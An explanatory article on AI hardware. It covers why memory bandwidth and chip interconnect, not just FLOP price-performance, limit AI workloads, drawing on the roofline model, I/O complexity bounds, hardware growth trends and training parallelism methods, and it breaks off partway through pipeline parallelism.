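# Memory bandwidth, interconnect and the choice of hardware metric that bounds AI capability

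## Operations, memory traffic and links: what can limit a chip

AI hardware consists of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the memory and cabling around them. People who forecast AI progress usually measure this hardware by its FLOP price-performance, which is the number of floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) that a dollar of hardware buys. Each floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication. But a chip also has to fetch numbers from memory and exchange results with other chips. Where those transfers take longer than the arithmetic, cheaper arithmetic does not make the computation faster. Does FLOP price-performance bound what AI can do, or does some other property of the hardware?

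Estimates of how fast AI hardware is growing depend on the measure used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more peak performance each year since 2023, but notes that performance on real workloads also depends on memory and interconnect bandwidth, among other things. Its researcher Jason Li (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, 2026) found that the capacity of the world's AI chips for running AI agents, on an index that accounts for memory and links, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

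### Inside an AI chip

An AI chip contains thousands of arithmetic units, which multiply and add numbers. The same piece of silicon holds a small amount of very fast memory, some tens of megabytes in the larger chips, and the arithmetic units can only work on numbers that have reached it. All other data stays in main memory, which in most AI chips is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is ordinary computer memory (DRAM) stacked in layers right beside the processor.

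No single chip is large enough to train a leading model, so chips also need links to one another, called the interconnect. Scale-up links join the chips within one server or rack, while the much slower scale-out links join servers across a data centre.

NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, is a convenient example because many analysts still use it as their standard unit. NVIDIA lists it with 80 GB of main memory and 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth. Its scale-up link, NVLink, carries 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting both directions. Its PCIe connection, through which data normally reaches the rest of the data centre, carries 128 GB/s. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200, from NVIDIA's next generation, with 180 GB of memory and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

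Three properties of a memory are easy to confuse. Capacity is the number of bytes it holds. Bandwidth is the number of bytes per second it delivers once data is flowing. Latency is the delay between a request for data and the arrival of the first byte.

Memory capacity is the most abrupt limit. A model with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 140 GB, so it does not fit on an 80 GB H100, however fast the memory is. For models up to this size, NVIDIA sells a version that joins two chips and has 188 GB. Bandwidth determines how long the chip takes to read what is in its memory. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read all 80 GB once.

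Latency does less harm when the software knows in advance which data it will need, since it can send the requests early. If a request takes half a microsecond to come back, the chip has to keep requests for about 1.7 MB of data outstanding at all times to use its whole bandwidth. A program that jumps around unpredictably in memory could not do this, but AI models consist of large, regular matrices, which the chip reads in a known order. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats capacity, bandwidth and latency as parts of one problem, and notes that latency has been even harder to improve than bandwidth. For most AI workloads, however, bandwidth and capacity matter more than latency.

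### Training, prefill and decode

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in matrices (rectangular tables). It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chip represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and multiplies that vector by one weight matrix after another. If the model uses all of its weights for every token, each weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token.

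Training sets the weights. The chips process enormous amounts of text, many thousands of tokens at a time, compare the model's predictions with the actual text, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Inference, or running the finished model, has two phases. In prefill, the chip reads the input, such as a question with a long document attached. It can process the input tokens together because they are all available from the start. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. To avoid repeating work, it stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a KV cache, which it rereads for each new token. Operators tend to process several users' sequences together, so that each reading of the weights serves them all. The number of sequences processed together is the batch size.

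For the hardware, the phases differ mainly in the shape of the arithmetic. Training and prefill combine many token vectors into a matrix, so the chip multiplies the weight matrix by another matrix. Decode for a single user multiplies the weight matrix by one vector. Both cases use the same weights and arithmetic units, but single-user decode does far less arithmetic per byte of memory traffic.

### The roofline model

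The standard tool for working out whether arithmetic or memory limits a computation is the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, developed for the multicore processors of the time. It requires two numbers about the chip, its peak FLOP/s and its memory bandwidth, and one about the computation. This last number is arithmetic intensity, the FLOP that the computation does per byte it moves to or from main memory. (Williams and colleagues prefer "operational intensity", because in older usage arithmetic intensity counted the traffic between the processor and its cache.) The model is then a single line:

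attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The product on the right, bytes per second times FLOP per byte, is the number of FLOP per second for which memory can supply data. On a graph of attainable speed against intensity, with logarithmic scales, this product is a rising slope and the peak is a flat line, which together look like a roof.

The slope and the flat line meet at an intensity equal to peak FLOP/s divided by memory bandwidth. This ratio is the chip's machine balance, or "ridge point" in the paper. A computation with a higher intensity is compute-bound, meaning arithmetic limits it, and one with a lower intensity is memory-bound.

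NVIDIA's page lists the H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s), with an asterisk. According to a footnote in an NVIDIA datasheet (2024), such figures assume sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips zeros that occur in a fixed pattern, and ordinary ("dense") matrices get half as much. The dense peak is therefore about 989 TFLOP/s. Dividing this by the memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s gives a machine balance of about 295 FLOP per byte. A computation that does fewer operations than this for each byte it fetches leaves part of the H100's arithmetic capacity idle.

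FLOP per dollar is a sensible guide for a compute-bound workload, but not for a memory-bound one, where doubling peak FLOP/s leaves the speed unchanged and doubling the memory bandwidth doubles it.

Williams and colleagues compare two generations of AMD's Opteron processor. The newer chip had twice as many cores, each with twice the peak arithmetic, so its peak was slightly more than four times as high. But both chips fitted the same socket and had the same memory channels, so bandwidth did not change. Machine balance therefore rose from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte. A program with an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte or less would have run no faster on the newer chip, despite its higher peak FLOP/s.

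Machine balance also depends on the number format, so comparisons across chips need care. With 64-bit numbers, which scientific computing often uses, the H100 peaks at 67 TFLOP/s and its balance is only 20. With 8-bit numbers, the dense peak is twice the 16-bit figure and the balance rises to about 590. But each number also takes half as many bytes as at 16 bits, which doubles the intensity of the same computation, so any computation that was compute-bound at 16 bits is still compute-bound at 8 bits.

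The same division works for links. The figures below are the number of dense 16-bit operations an H100 could do in the time it takes to move one byte over each path.

| Path | Bandwidth | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory (HBM) | 3,350 GB/s | about 295 |
| NVLink, to nearby chips | 900 GB/s | about 1,100 |
| PCIe, towards the rest of the data centre | 128 GB/s | about 7,700 |

A workload that splits its matrices across many chips must therefore do far more arithmetic per byte sent between chips than per byte read from a chip's own memory. Otherwise the links limit its speed, even if each chip would be compute-bound on its own.

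The roofline is an upper bound, and real programs can fall well below it. On the older Opteron, Williams and colleagues measured a sustainable bandwidth of 15 GB/s for fully optimised code. This fell to 11 GB/s without instructions that request data early, and to 4.8 GB/s when data was also not kept in the memory attached to the processor using it. Similarly, the arithmetic peak of 17.6 billion FLOP/s halved for code with an uneven mix of additions and multiplications. Utilisation, the share of peak FLOP/s that a computation achieves, therefore depends on software as well as hardware, and a low figure does not by itself prove that memory is the limit.

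### Matrix times matrix, matrix times vector

Multiplying two n × n matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 2n³ FLOP, because each of the n² entries in the product needs n multiplications and about n additions. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, which moves 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes. The intensity is therefore 2n³ / 6n², or n/3 FLOP per byte.

Intensity grows with the size of the matrices because each number the chip fetches takes part in n multiplications. On an H100 the product becomes compute-bound when the intensity, n/3, reaches 295, at an n of roughly 900. With n = 256 the intensity is about 85, and memory bandwidth limits the chip to 29% of its peak. With n = 8,192 the arithmetic takes about 1.1 milliseconds and the memory traffic only 0.12 milliseconds. The chip can do both at the same time, so the memory traffic adds almost no time.

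Multiplying the same kind of matrix by a single vector takes one multiplication and one addition for each matrix entry, or 2n² FLOP in all. The chip has to read the n² entries, which take up 2n² bytes (the vectors are negligible). The intensity is therefore about 1, and a larger matrix doesn't help here, because each entry is still used in only one multiplication. For n = 8,192, the arithmetic would take about 0.14 microseconds, but reading the matrix takes 40 microseconds. The H100 reaches 3.35 TFLOP/s, or about 0.3% of its peak.

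Multiplying a matrix by a small number of vectors falls between the two cases. The intensity is close to the number of vectors, as long as that number is small compared with n. With 32 vectors, the intensity is about 32 and the ceiling rises to about 11% of peak, which is why batch size matters so much in decode.

Gholami and colleagues tested this contrast by running BERT-Base, which processes all of its tokens at once, and GPT-2, which generates them one by one, on an Intel server processor with a batch size of one. The two models have largely the same configuration and need similar numbers of FLOP, but GPT-2 took significantly longer at every sequence length. Its memory traffic was orders of magnitude higher and its arithmetic intensity correspondingly lower. These were small models on a general-purpose processor, so the exact timings don't apply to an H100, but the mechanism does. Gholami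 and colleagues qualify this result by noting that long inputs and large batches turn the work back into matrix-matrix multiplication.

### How much on-chip memory can help

The intensity of n/3 holds only if the chip fetches each entry once and stores it on the chip for as long as it is needed. Three matrices with n = 900 take up about 5 MB, which fits on the chip. Much larger matrices do not fit, so the chip has to work through them in blocks and read many entries more than once. How much extra traffic does this cause, and could a better order of operations avoid it?

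Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, settled the question of minimum memory traffic for ordinary matrix multiplication. They considered a machine with a fast memory that holds S numbers and an unlimited slow memory, and described its work as a game with pebbles on a diagram. Each point of the diagram stands for an input or the result of an operation. A red pebble on a point means that the number is in fast memory, and a blue pebble means that slow memory holds a copy. The player starts with blue pebbles on the inputs and must end with blue pebbles on the outputs, with at most S red pebbles on the diagram at any time. Computing a result places a red pebble on its point, and is allowed only when all the numbers that go into it have red pebbles. Adding a red pebble to a point that has a blue one is a read from slow memory, and adding a blue pebble to a point that has a red one is a write.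 The aim is to finish with as few reads and writes as possible.

Hong and Kung proved that multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the standard method, which forms n³ products, takes at least on the order of n³/√S reads and writes, whatever the strategy. Here S is the number of values that fast memory can hold, and "on the order of" means up to a constant factor. The proof divides the calculation into stretches of S reads and writes each. During one stretch, the chip can use at most 2S numbers that were already in fast memory or are read from slow memory, and from these it can form only on the order of S√S products. The calculation therefore needs at least about n³/(S√S) stretches, and multiplying by S reads and writes per stretch gives n³/√S. Simple methods that work in square blocks achieve this, so the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

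For the designer of a chip the consequence is rather strict. Dividing the operations by the traffic shows that the machine can do at most on the order of √S operations per number it fetches. Better software can bring a program up to this limit but not past it. Once the arithmetic units are fast enough to reach it, making them faster achieves nothing without more on-chip memory or more bandwidth. (The bound applies to the ordinary way of multiplying matrices, and not to methods such as Strassen's that need fewer multiplications.)

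Kung (1986), in *Memory Requirements for Balanced Computer Architectures*, turned this into a rule for how chips have to grow. He calls a processor balanced for a computation if the arithmetic and the data transfer take equal time. If a new generation multiplies arithmetic speed by a factor a while bandwidth stays the same, restoring the balance for matrix multiplication takes a² times as much local memory. This is because the processor must do a times as many operations per number fetched, and that ratio grows only with the square root of the memory.

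An H100 has a machine balance of 295 FLOP per byte, or about 590 FLOP per 16-bit number. If the chip holds a square block of the output in on-chip memory and streams the inputs past it, the operations per number fetched equal the side of the block. A block of 590 by 590 numbers is therefore large enough to match the machine balance, and it takes up about 0.7 MB. Present chips have more than enough on-chip memory to do this for large matrix products. But if arithmetic throughput grew tenfold with no change in bandwidth, the block would need a side of 5,900 and would take up about 70 MB, a hundred times as much. Designers would then have to give a lot of silicon to memory, find more bandwidth, or accept that the chip rarely reaches its peak.

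Some other computations need even more memory than matrix multiplication to stay balanced. For sorting and the fast Fourier transform (a standard method in signal processing), Kung found that the memory has to grow from M to M^a, which soon becomes impractical. For multiplying a matrix by a vector, he found that only more bandwidth restores the balance. More local memory doesn't help because, as noted above, each matrix entry takes part in only one multiplication, so there is nothing to gain from keeping it nearby.

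In their summary, Hong and Kung list matrix-vector multiplication as needing comparatively little traffic because they assume that the machine can generate the matrix entries as it goes along. A chip can't generate a trained model's weights this way, so it has to read every one of them from memory.

Kung's rule also applies to a group of processors treated as one large processor. In a chain of p processors, only the two at the ends communicate with the outside. The chain can do p times the arithmetic of one processor but has no more outside bandwidth, so for matrix multiplication it needs p² times the memory, or p times as much in each processor. In a square grid of p by p processors, arithmetic grows by a factor of p², while outside bandwidth grows with the edge, by a factor of p. Arithmetic therefore outgrows bandwidth by only a factor of p, so total memory must grow by p², which the p²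 processors already provide. The arrangement of the links can matter as much as their speed, because lengthening a chain requires more memory in every processor and enlarging a grid does not.

One response to these limits is to use each number in many operations after reading it from memory. In *Why Systolic Architectures?* (1982), Kung advocated systolic designs, which do this by having arithmetic units pass numbers directly to their neighbours. He stated that such designs speed up compute-bound problems, so they don't help with a matrix-vector product, which is limited by memory access.

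### The memory wall

People worried that memory would hold back processors long before language models existed. The best-known statement of this concern is a short note by Wulf and McKee (1995), *Hitting the Memory Wall*. They observed that processors and memory were both improving exponentially, but processors were improving at a faster rate, so the gap between them was also growing exponentially. Their argument was about latency in the ordinary processors of the time, which relied on a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data.

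If a fraction p of memory accesses find their data in the cache, the average access time is

average time = p × (cache time) + (1 − p) × (DRAM time)

Wulf and McKee made generous assumptions. The cache keeps pace with the processor and answers in one cycle. It is also perfect, in that it misses only when the program touches a location for the first time. Even so, 1 − p is not zero, and as DRAM time grows in terms of processor cycles, the second term eventually takes over. At least one instruction in five refers to memory. Once the average access takes more than five instruction times, memory alone determines how fast the program runs, and a faster processor makes no difference. That is the wall. (Gholami and colleagues retell this with the 20% as the share of data missing from the cache, but in the original it is the share of instructions that refer to memory.)

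To estimate when computers would hit the memory wall, Wulf and McKee assumed that 1% of accesses miss, that a miss initially takes four cycles, and that processors improve by 80% a year and DRAM by 7%. On these assumptions, a miss would take more than 700 cycles after ten years, and the average access would take 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. This put the wall less than a decade away. They wrote that earlier predictions that computers would stop improving had all failed because of some unstated assumption, and that theirs was "probably wrong too".

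The note's prediction was wrong for most programs, at least about the date. *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, a critique of the note, identifies the assumption of a fixed miss probability as the main mistake. When a program works longer on the same data, first accesses make up a smaller share of the total, so the miss rate falls. Caches also fetch a whole block of neighbouring data at each miss, which turns many first accesses into hits, and processors began requesting data before programs needed it. The forecast that processors would improve by 80% a year was also wrong. Between the two Opterons, the clock rose only from 2.2 to 2.3 GHz, and the extra performance came from more cores doing more operations per cycle.

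This eased the latency problem but made the bandwidth problem worse, because four times the arithmetic needs up to four times the data. Requesting data early hides the delay but does not reduce the number of bytes that must move from memory to the processor.

Caches also lose most of their value in decode. For each new token the chip reads all the weights it uses, perhaps 140 GB, but it has only tens of megabytes of on-chip memory, so it overwrites each weight before needing it again for the next token. The miss rate for the weights is close to 100%, whereas Wulf and McKee worried about a rate of 1%. The workload can still run at full memory speed, because the order of the reads is known beforehand, but no faster. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a chip specialised in reasoning models, describes language-model inference as increasingly limited by the memory wall, and more so when models write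 long outputs. More bandwidth would relieve this, but Gholami and colleagues find that bandwidth has grown much more slowly than peak arithmetic over the past two decades.

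## How fast arithmetic, memory bandwidth and links have grown

Gholami and colleagues start their comparison from the type of computer that Yann LeCun used in 1998 to train LeNet-5, an early model for reading handwritten digits. They find that over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew about 60,000-fold, the bandwidth of its main memory about 100-fold, and the bandwidth of the links between chips about 30-fold. Arithmetic speed tripled every two years (73% a year), while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold (26% a year) and link bandwidth 1.4-fold (18% a year).

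Small differences in annual growth become very large over two decades. On these figures, machine balance (the number of operations per byte that a computation needs to keep the arithmetic units busy) rose about 600-fold.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 chips commonly used in AI experiments between 2010 and 2023. Peak 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.3 years, memory capacity every 4 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. These doubling times correspond to annual growth of about 35% for arithmetic, 19% for capacity and 18% for bandwidth.

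The two studies roughly agree about memory. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for the doubling time of bandwidth runs from 3 to 5 years, or 15% to 26% a year, and the estimate by Gholami and colleagues lies at its upper end. But they disagree about arithmetic by a factor of two, for three reasons:

- **Chips.** Gholami and colleagues begin with a general-purpose processor and end with AI accelerators, so their trend includes the gain from switching to a different kind of chip. Epoch AI's sample consists of accelerators throughout.
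- **Period.** The longer series starts more than a decade earlier.
- **Number format.** Epoch AI's 35% compares 32-bit arithmetic with 32-bit arithmetic. Gholami and colleagues track peak performance, and they credit the move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers with a more than tenfold increase. Taking a factor of ten out of their 60,000 would lower the annual rate from 73% to about 55%.

How fast link bandwidth has grown depends on which links one counts. According to Epoch AI, the PCIe connections of AI chips went from 32 GB/s in 2011 to 128 GB/s in 2023, only 12% a year. But by 2023 the H100 also had NVLink, at 900 GB/s. The bandwidth of the fastest link available at each date grew about 32% a year, almost as fast as 32-bit arithmetic. However, NVLink only reaches nearby chips, so the 12% rate is the better guide to traffic that has to cross a data centre.

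### Tensor cores and shorter numbers

Arithmetic units for shorter numbers take up less space, so more of them fit on a chip. Shorter number formats arrived at about the same time as tensor cores, which multiply small matrices instead of single numbers. Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is on average about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, and that 8-bit arithmetic is about 13 times as fast. An eightfold gain is three doublings, or about seven years of progress at the 32-bit rate. On the H100, the gains are about 15-fold for 16-bit arithmetic and 30-fold for 8-bit.

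Shorter numbers also reduce memory traffic, since the same bandwidth delivers twice as many 16-bit numbers per second as 32-bit ones. The table compares this effect with the gain in arithmetic speed on an H100, using its peak dense arithmetic rates and 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

| Format | Peak arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | Numbers read from memory per second | Operations per number read |
|---|---|---|---|
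| 32-bit, ordinary units | about 66 | 0.84 trillion | about 80 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 989 | 1.68 trillion | about 590 |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 1,979 | 3.35 trillion | about 590 |

The step from 16 to 8 bits leaves the balance unchanged, as noted above, but the step from ordinary 32-bit to 16-bit tensor arithmetic increases the arithmetic 15-fold and the supply of numbers only twofold. If halving the number of bits accounts for a factor of two here as well, the other factor of seven or so comes from tensor cores and related changes in design. (The split is rough, since tensor cores are partly so fast because they work with short numbers.)

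Designers could add so much arithmetic without adding memory bandwidth in proportion because matrix units use each input several times. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the first tensor cores, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017. Each one multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third, doing 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle. Every entry of the two multiplied matrices is used in four multiplications, so the unit needs far fewer inputs per operation than one that multiplies a single pair of numbers. This suits training and prefill very well but doesn't help with the matrix-vector products of single-user decode.

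A forecaster who extends the fast trend in peak FLOP/s therefore assumes that growth will continue at a rate that depended on two large gains, which designers can't repeat indefinitely. Number formats are already down to 4 bits, which leaves little room to shrink them further. Del Sozzo and colleagues raise this objection to "Huang's law", a much-quoted growth rate for NVIDIA's chips that compares newer chips at 4 bits with older ones at 16. They find that progress is about half as fast when the format stays the same.

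### Growth per chip up to 2025

Both long-run studies are now dated, as they end before NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI has since moved its data to a database, which covers more than 180 accelerators according to its *Machine learning hardware*. When it introduced the database, Epoch AI estimated that raw operations per second were growing about 20% a year, with further gains from tensor cores and shorter formats. This is slower than the 35% in the 2023 study, probably because chip designers have focused on tensor cores instead of ordinary arithmetic.

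Del Sozzo and colleagues give more recent rates for memory. They collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs, such as the H100) released between 2007 and 2025, and fitted an exponential trend to each specification. For arithmetic, they use the fastest units on each chip, so the series switches to tensor cores once these appear. They exclude the extra speed from sparsity. Chips released before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so the series uses their 32-bit figures instead.

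| Sample | Growth in peak arithmetic per year | Growth in memory bandwidth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues: server hardware, 20 years | 73% | 26% |
| Epoch AI: 47 AI chips, 2010–2023 | 35% (32-bit) | 18% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues: 102 NVIDIA GPUs, 2007–2025 | 62% (16-bit) | 23% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues: NVIDIA's top GPU of each year | 69% (16-bit) | 30% |

Memory capacity grew at nearly the same rate as bandwidth in both NVIDIA samples. Both grew somewhat faster in chips with HBM, which NVIDIA has used since 2016, than in the whole sample, at 27% a year for bandwidth and 32% for capacity. HBM narrowed the gap with arithmetic but did not close it. Across all 102 GPUs, machine balance at 16 bits rose by 32.5% a year, doubling every two and a half years.

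These rates describe NVIDIA's products and depend partly on what counts as one chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues count a GPU made of two pieces of silicon as one chip, and NVIDIA's leading models have had two pieces since Blackwell. Part of the recent growth per chip therefore comes from putting more silicon into each product, and buyers pay for the extra silicon. The power rating of the top GPU also rose, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

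### What a dollar buys

Growth in performance per chip matters most for speed, such as how quickly a given number of chips can produce one user's answer. The cost of running a model depends on performance per dollar, and the number of users the world can serve depends on total performance across all chips. These three quantities have grown at very different rates, and people often confuse them when arguing about hardware.

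Most research on hardware prices covers arithmetic performance. An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found that 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33% a year. For GPUs common in AI research, the rate was 40% a year, though the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI suspected that the rate was higher because researchers had moved to better GPUs over time.

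Epoch AI uses a different measure and estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval: 36% to 66%). It weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so even an excellent chip barely affects the result if few people buy it. It also counts bit-operations, meaning operations per second times the number of bits in each number. Doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long leaves this count unchanged, so shorter formats affect the estimate less than they would affect a plain count of operations. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

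Prices are a weak point of all these series. NVIDIA's prices include a large profit margin, whereas Epoch AI prices the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes them look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

Published series for memory bandwidth per dollar are much rarer, but Del Sozzo and colleagues provide one. Across the NVIDIA GPUs with known release prices, bandwidth per dollar grew by 7.8% a year, against 40.8% for 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar. For the top GPU of each year the figure was only 5.6%. At 7.8%, bandwidth per dollar takes about nine years to double, while arithmetic per dollar takes two. (These are nominal prices, so growth after inflation would be a few percentage points higher in both cases.)

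The main reason is that release prices rose too, by 15% a year on average and by 23% for the top GPUs. Bandwidth grew only slightly faster than prices, while arithmetic outpaced them by a wider margin. Bandwidth per dollar grew at similar rates with and without HBM, because GPUs with HBM cost more.

Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers about 200 times the performance in bit-operations, or 37 times as much per dollar. Memory bandwidth rose 11-fold, from 0.73 to 8 TB/s, so a dollar buys only about twice as much bandwidth. This comparison covers only two chips, but it agrees with the fitted trends.

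The price of a GPU covers its arithmetic, its links and NVIDIA's margin as well as its memory, so slow growth in bandwidth per dollar does not show that memory itself has barely become cheaper. But an operator whose workload is memory-bound has to buy the whole chip anyway. For this operator, bandwidth per dollar describes the cost of running models better than the faster-growing series does, at least until someone sells chips with a different mix of arithmetic and bandwidth.

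### All chips sold

Epoch AI's headline figures appear to show total bandwidth growing faster than total arithmetic, although these trends suggest the opposite. In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips shipped since 2022 had a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, and that this total was growing 4.1-fold a year. It puts the growth of total computing capacity at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

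The gap between 3.3 and 4.1 probably arises because the two figures measure growth differently. Epoch AI fits the 3.3 to the arithmetic sold in each quarter, whereas the 4.1 describes a running total of sales that starts in 2022. A running total that starts near zero grows faster than the sales added to it. If sales grew by a constant factor of 3.3 a year, the running total would grow 4.3-fold in the second year, 3.5-fold in the third and 3.4-fold in the fourth.

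Adding up Epoch AI's published quarterly estimates allows a like-for-like comparison of total arithmetic performance and total memory bandwidth. In H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same arithmetic performance), the running total rose from about 0.28 million at the end of 2022 to 16.5 million at the end of September 2025, or 4.4-fold a year. That is slightly faster than bandwidth grew, but the figure is a little too high because the data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei only start in 2024. With NVIDIA and Google alone, it is 4.1-fold, so the two totals have grown at about the same rate.

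The published intervals don't settle the matter either. The bandwidth interval, 4.0 to 4.5, is narrow, but Epoch AI obtained it only by varying which version of each chip it assumes, and some versions have faster memory than others. The computing capacity interval, 2.7 to 4.1, reflects how far quarterly sales scatter around the trend.

Bandwidth per chip has long lagged arithmetic, so even equal growth in the two totals needs explaining. Each total's growth is the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in what a dollar buys, and the spending is the same for both. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips, adjusted for inflation, rose from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, or about 2.7-fold a year. Bit-operations per dollar rose only about 1.4-fold a year between the same two quarters. Most of the growth in total arithmetic therefore came from buying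 more hardware, which adds bandwidth as well as arithmetic.

Spending makes the two totals look more alike, but it can't remove a gap between them. That would require the chips sold since 2022 to have departed from the long-run trend, and they largely did. A B200 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents and has 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth, so that generation hardly widened the gap. At Epoch AI's prices of $25,000 for an H100 and $37,000 for a B200, the B200 offers about 70% more arithmetic per dollar and about 60% more bandwidth per dollar.

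The shift from the H100 to the H200 also raised total bandwidth, without changing the count of H100-equivalents. NVIDIA's H200 has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 but faster memory and 76% more of it. Epoch AI estimates that the H200's share of that generation's shipments rose from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025. The H20, which NVIDIA designed to comply with US export rules, has even more bandwidth relative to its arithmetic performance.

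One can check this against the stock of chips. Epoch AI's quarterly table adds up to 6.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, to roughly 21 million. If the 70 million TB/s of bandwidth belongs to about the same chips, each H100-equivalent gets 3.4 TB/s, almost exactly what an H100 has. Relative to its computing power, the average AI chip therefore has about as much bandwidth as the H100, a chip from 2022. That is better than the long-run trend would suggest, but the H100's imbalance between arithmetic and bandwidth remains.

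Total bandwidth is only a rough proxy for the capacity to run models. Epoch AI counts chips when they ship, which may be well before anyone installs them, and some of the specifications for Huawei's and Amazon's chips are estimates. The total also doesn't account for the links between chips, which limit how much of the combined bandwidth a single model can use.

More recent data from Epoch AI show that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023, when H100 sales took off. The older figure of 3.3 is an average that includes that surge, so a forecast that extends it would probably be too high. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation.

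## What limits the training of a large model

Pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, is mostly compute-bound on a single chip because its matrix multiplications process thousands of tokens at once. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimate that a typical multiplication in training Falcon-180B, a language model with 180 billion weights, combined a 12,288 × 6,144 block of weights with the vectors of 2,048 tokens. With 16-bit numbers, this multiplication requires about 1,370 FLOP per byte of memory traffic, more than four times the H100's machine balance of 295. An H100 would need about 0.31 milliseconds for the arithmetic and only 0.07 milliseconds for the memory traffic.

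A single H100 running at its peak would take 16,000 years to complete the largest training run with a public estimate, that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers therefore divide the work among many thousands of chips, which must exchange results. If the model and the batch stay the same, adding chips leaves each one with less arithmetic to do, but the traffic per chip falls more slowly or not at all, so at some point the links can't carry results as fast as the chips produce them.

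### Four ways to divide the work

Developers combine four methods of dividing the work. The table uses Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas to give each method's total traffic per training step (one update of the weights). In these formulas, n is the number of parts into which a method divides the work, N is the number of weights, b is the number of tokens per batch, L is the number of layers, d is the length of a token's vector, and f is the inner width of a layer.

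| Method | What the chips send | How often | Numbers sent per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients (the correction for each weight) | Once per step | 2N(n − 1) |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results for each token | Several times per layer | about 8bL√(dfn), for large n |
| Pipeline parallelism | Each token's vector | At each boundary between groups of layers | 2bd(n − 1) |
| Expert parallelism | Each token's vector | Between layers | 2bd(L − 1)(n − 1)/n |

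In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different parts of the batch. They add up their gradients so that all copies make the same update. In this exchange, each copy receives about two numbers per weight, or four bytes at 16 bits, however many copies there are. Each copy does about six operations per weight for every token it processes. The number of weights cancels out, so the arithmetic per byte received is about 1.5 times the number of tokens each copy processes per update.

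The network between standard H100 servers delivers about 50 GB/s to each chip in each direction. In the time one byte takes to arrive, the chip could do almost 20,000 operations, so each copy of the model needs at least 13,000 tokens per step to stay busy. A batch of 4 million tokens is enough for about 300 copies. With more copies, the chips spend part of each step waiting for gradients.

Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across chips. Each chip multiplies its own block, and the chips have to add up their partial results before the next multiplication can start. If the matrices are split along both dimensions, total traffic grows only with the square root of the number of chips, so traffic per chip falls, but more slowly than arithmetic per chip. By the same formulas, communication doesn't slow an H100 down if its block is at least about 2,900 numbers on a side over NVLink, or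 26,400 over the slower server network. A full matrix of 12,288 × 49,152 has fewer entries than a block of the second size, so splitting it across servers would slow the chips down. This is why developers normally confine tensor parallelism to chips that share NVLink.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips some of the model's layers, and each group passes its token vectors to the next. This needs little bandwidth. Falcon-180B's developers used 64 copies of the model, each split into eight pipeline stages. With 16-bit values, this layout would send about 45 terabytes of gradients between copies in each training step, but only 1.4 terabytes of token vectors between stages.

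The drawback is that later stages sit idle until the first results reach them. Developers therefore cut the batch into m smaller pieces and send them through one after another. In a simple schedule with n stages, the idle share is (n − 1)/(n − 1 + m), or 18% with eight stages and 32 pieces. Better schedules can remove nearly all the idle time, but they still need about twice as many pieces as stages. Smaller pieces also make each chip reread its weights more often for the same amount of arithmetic, so memory bandwidth can become a problem again.

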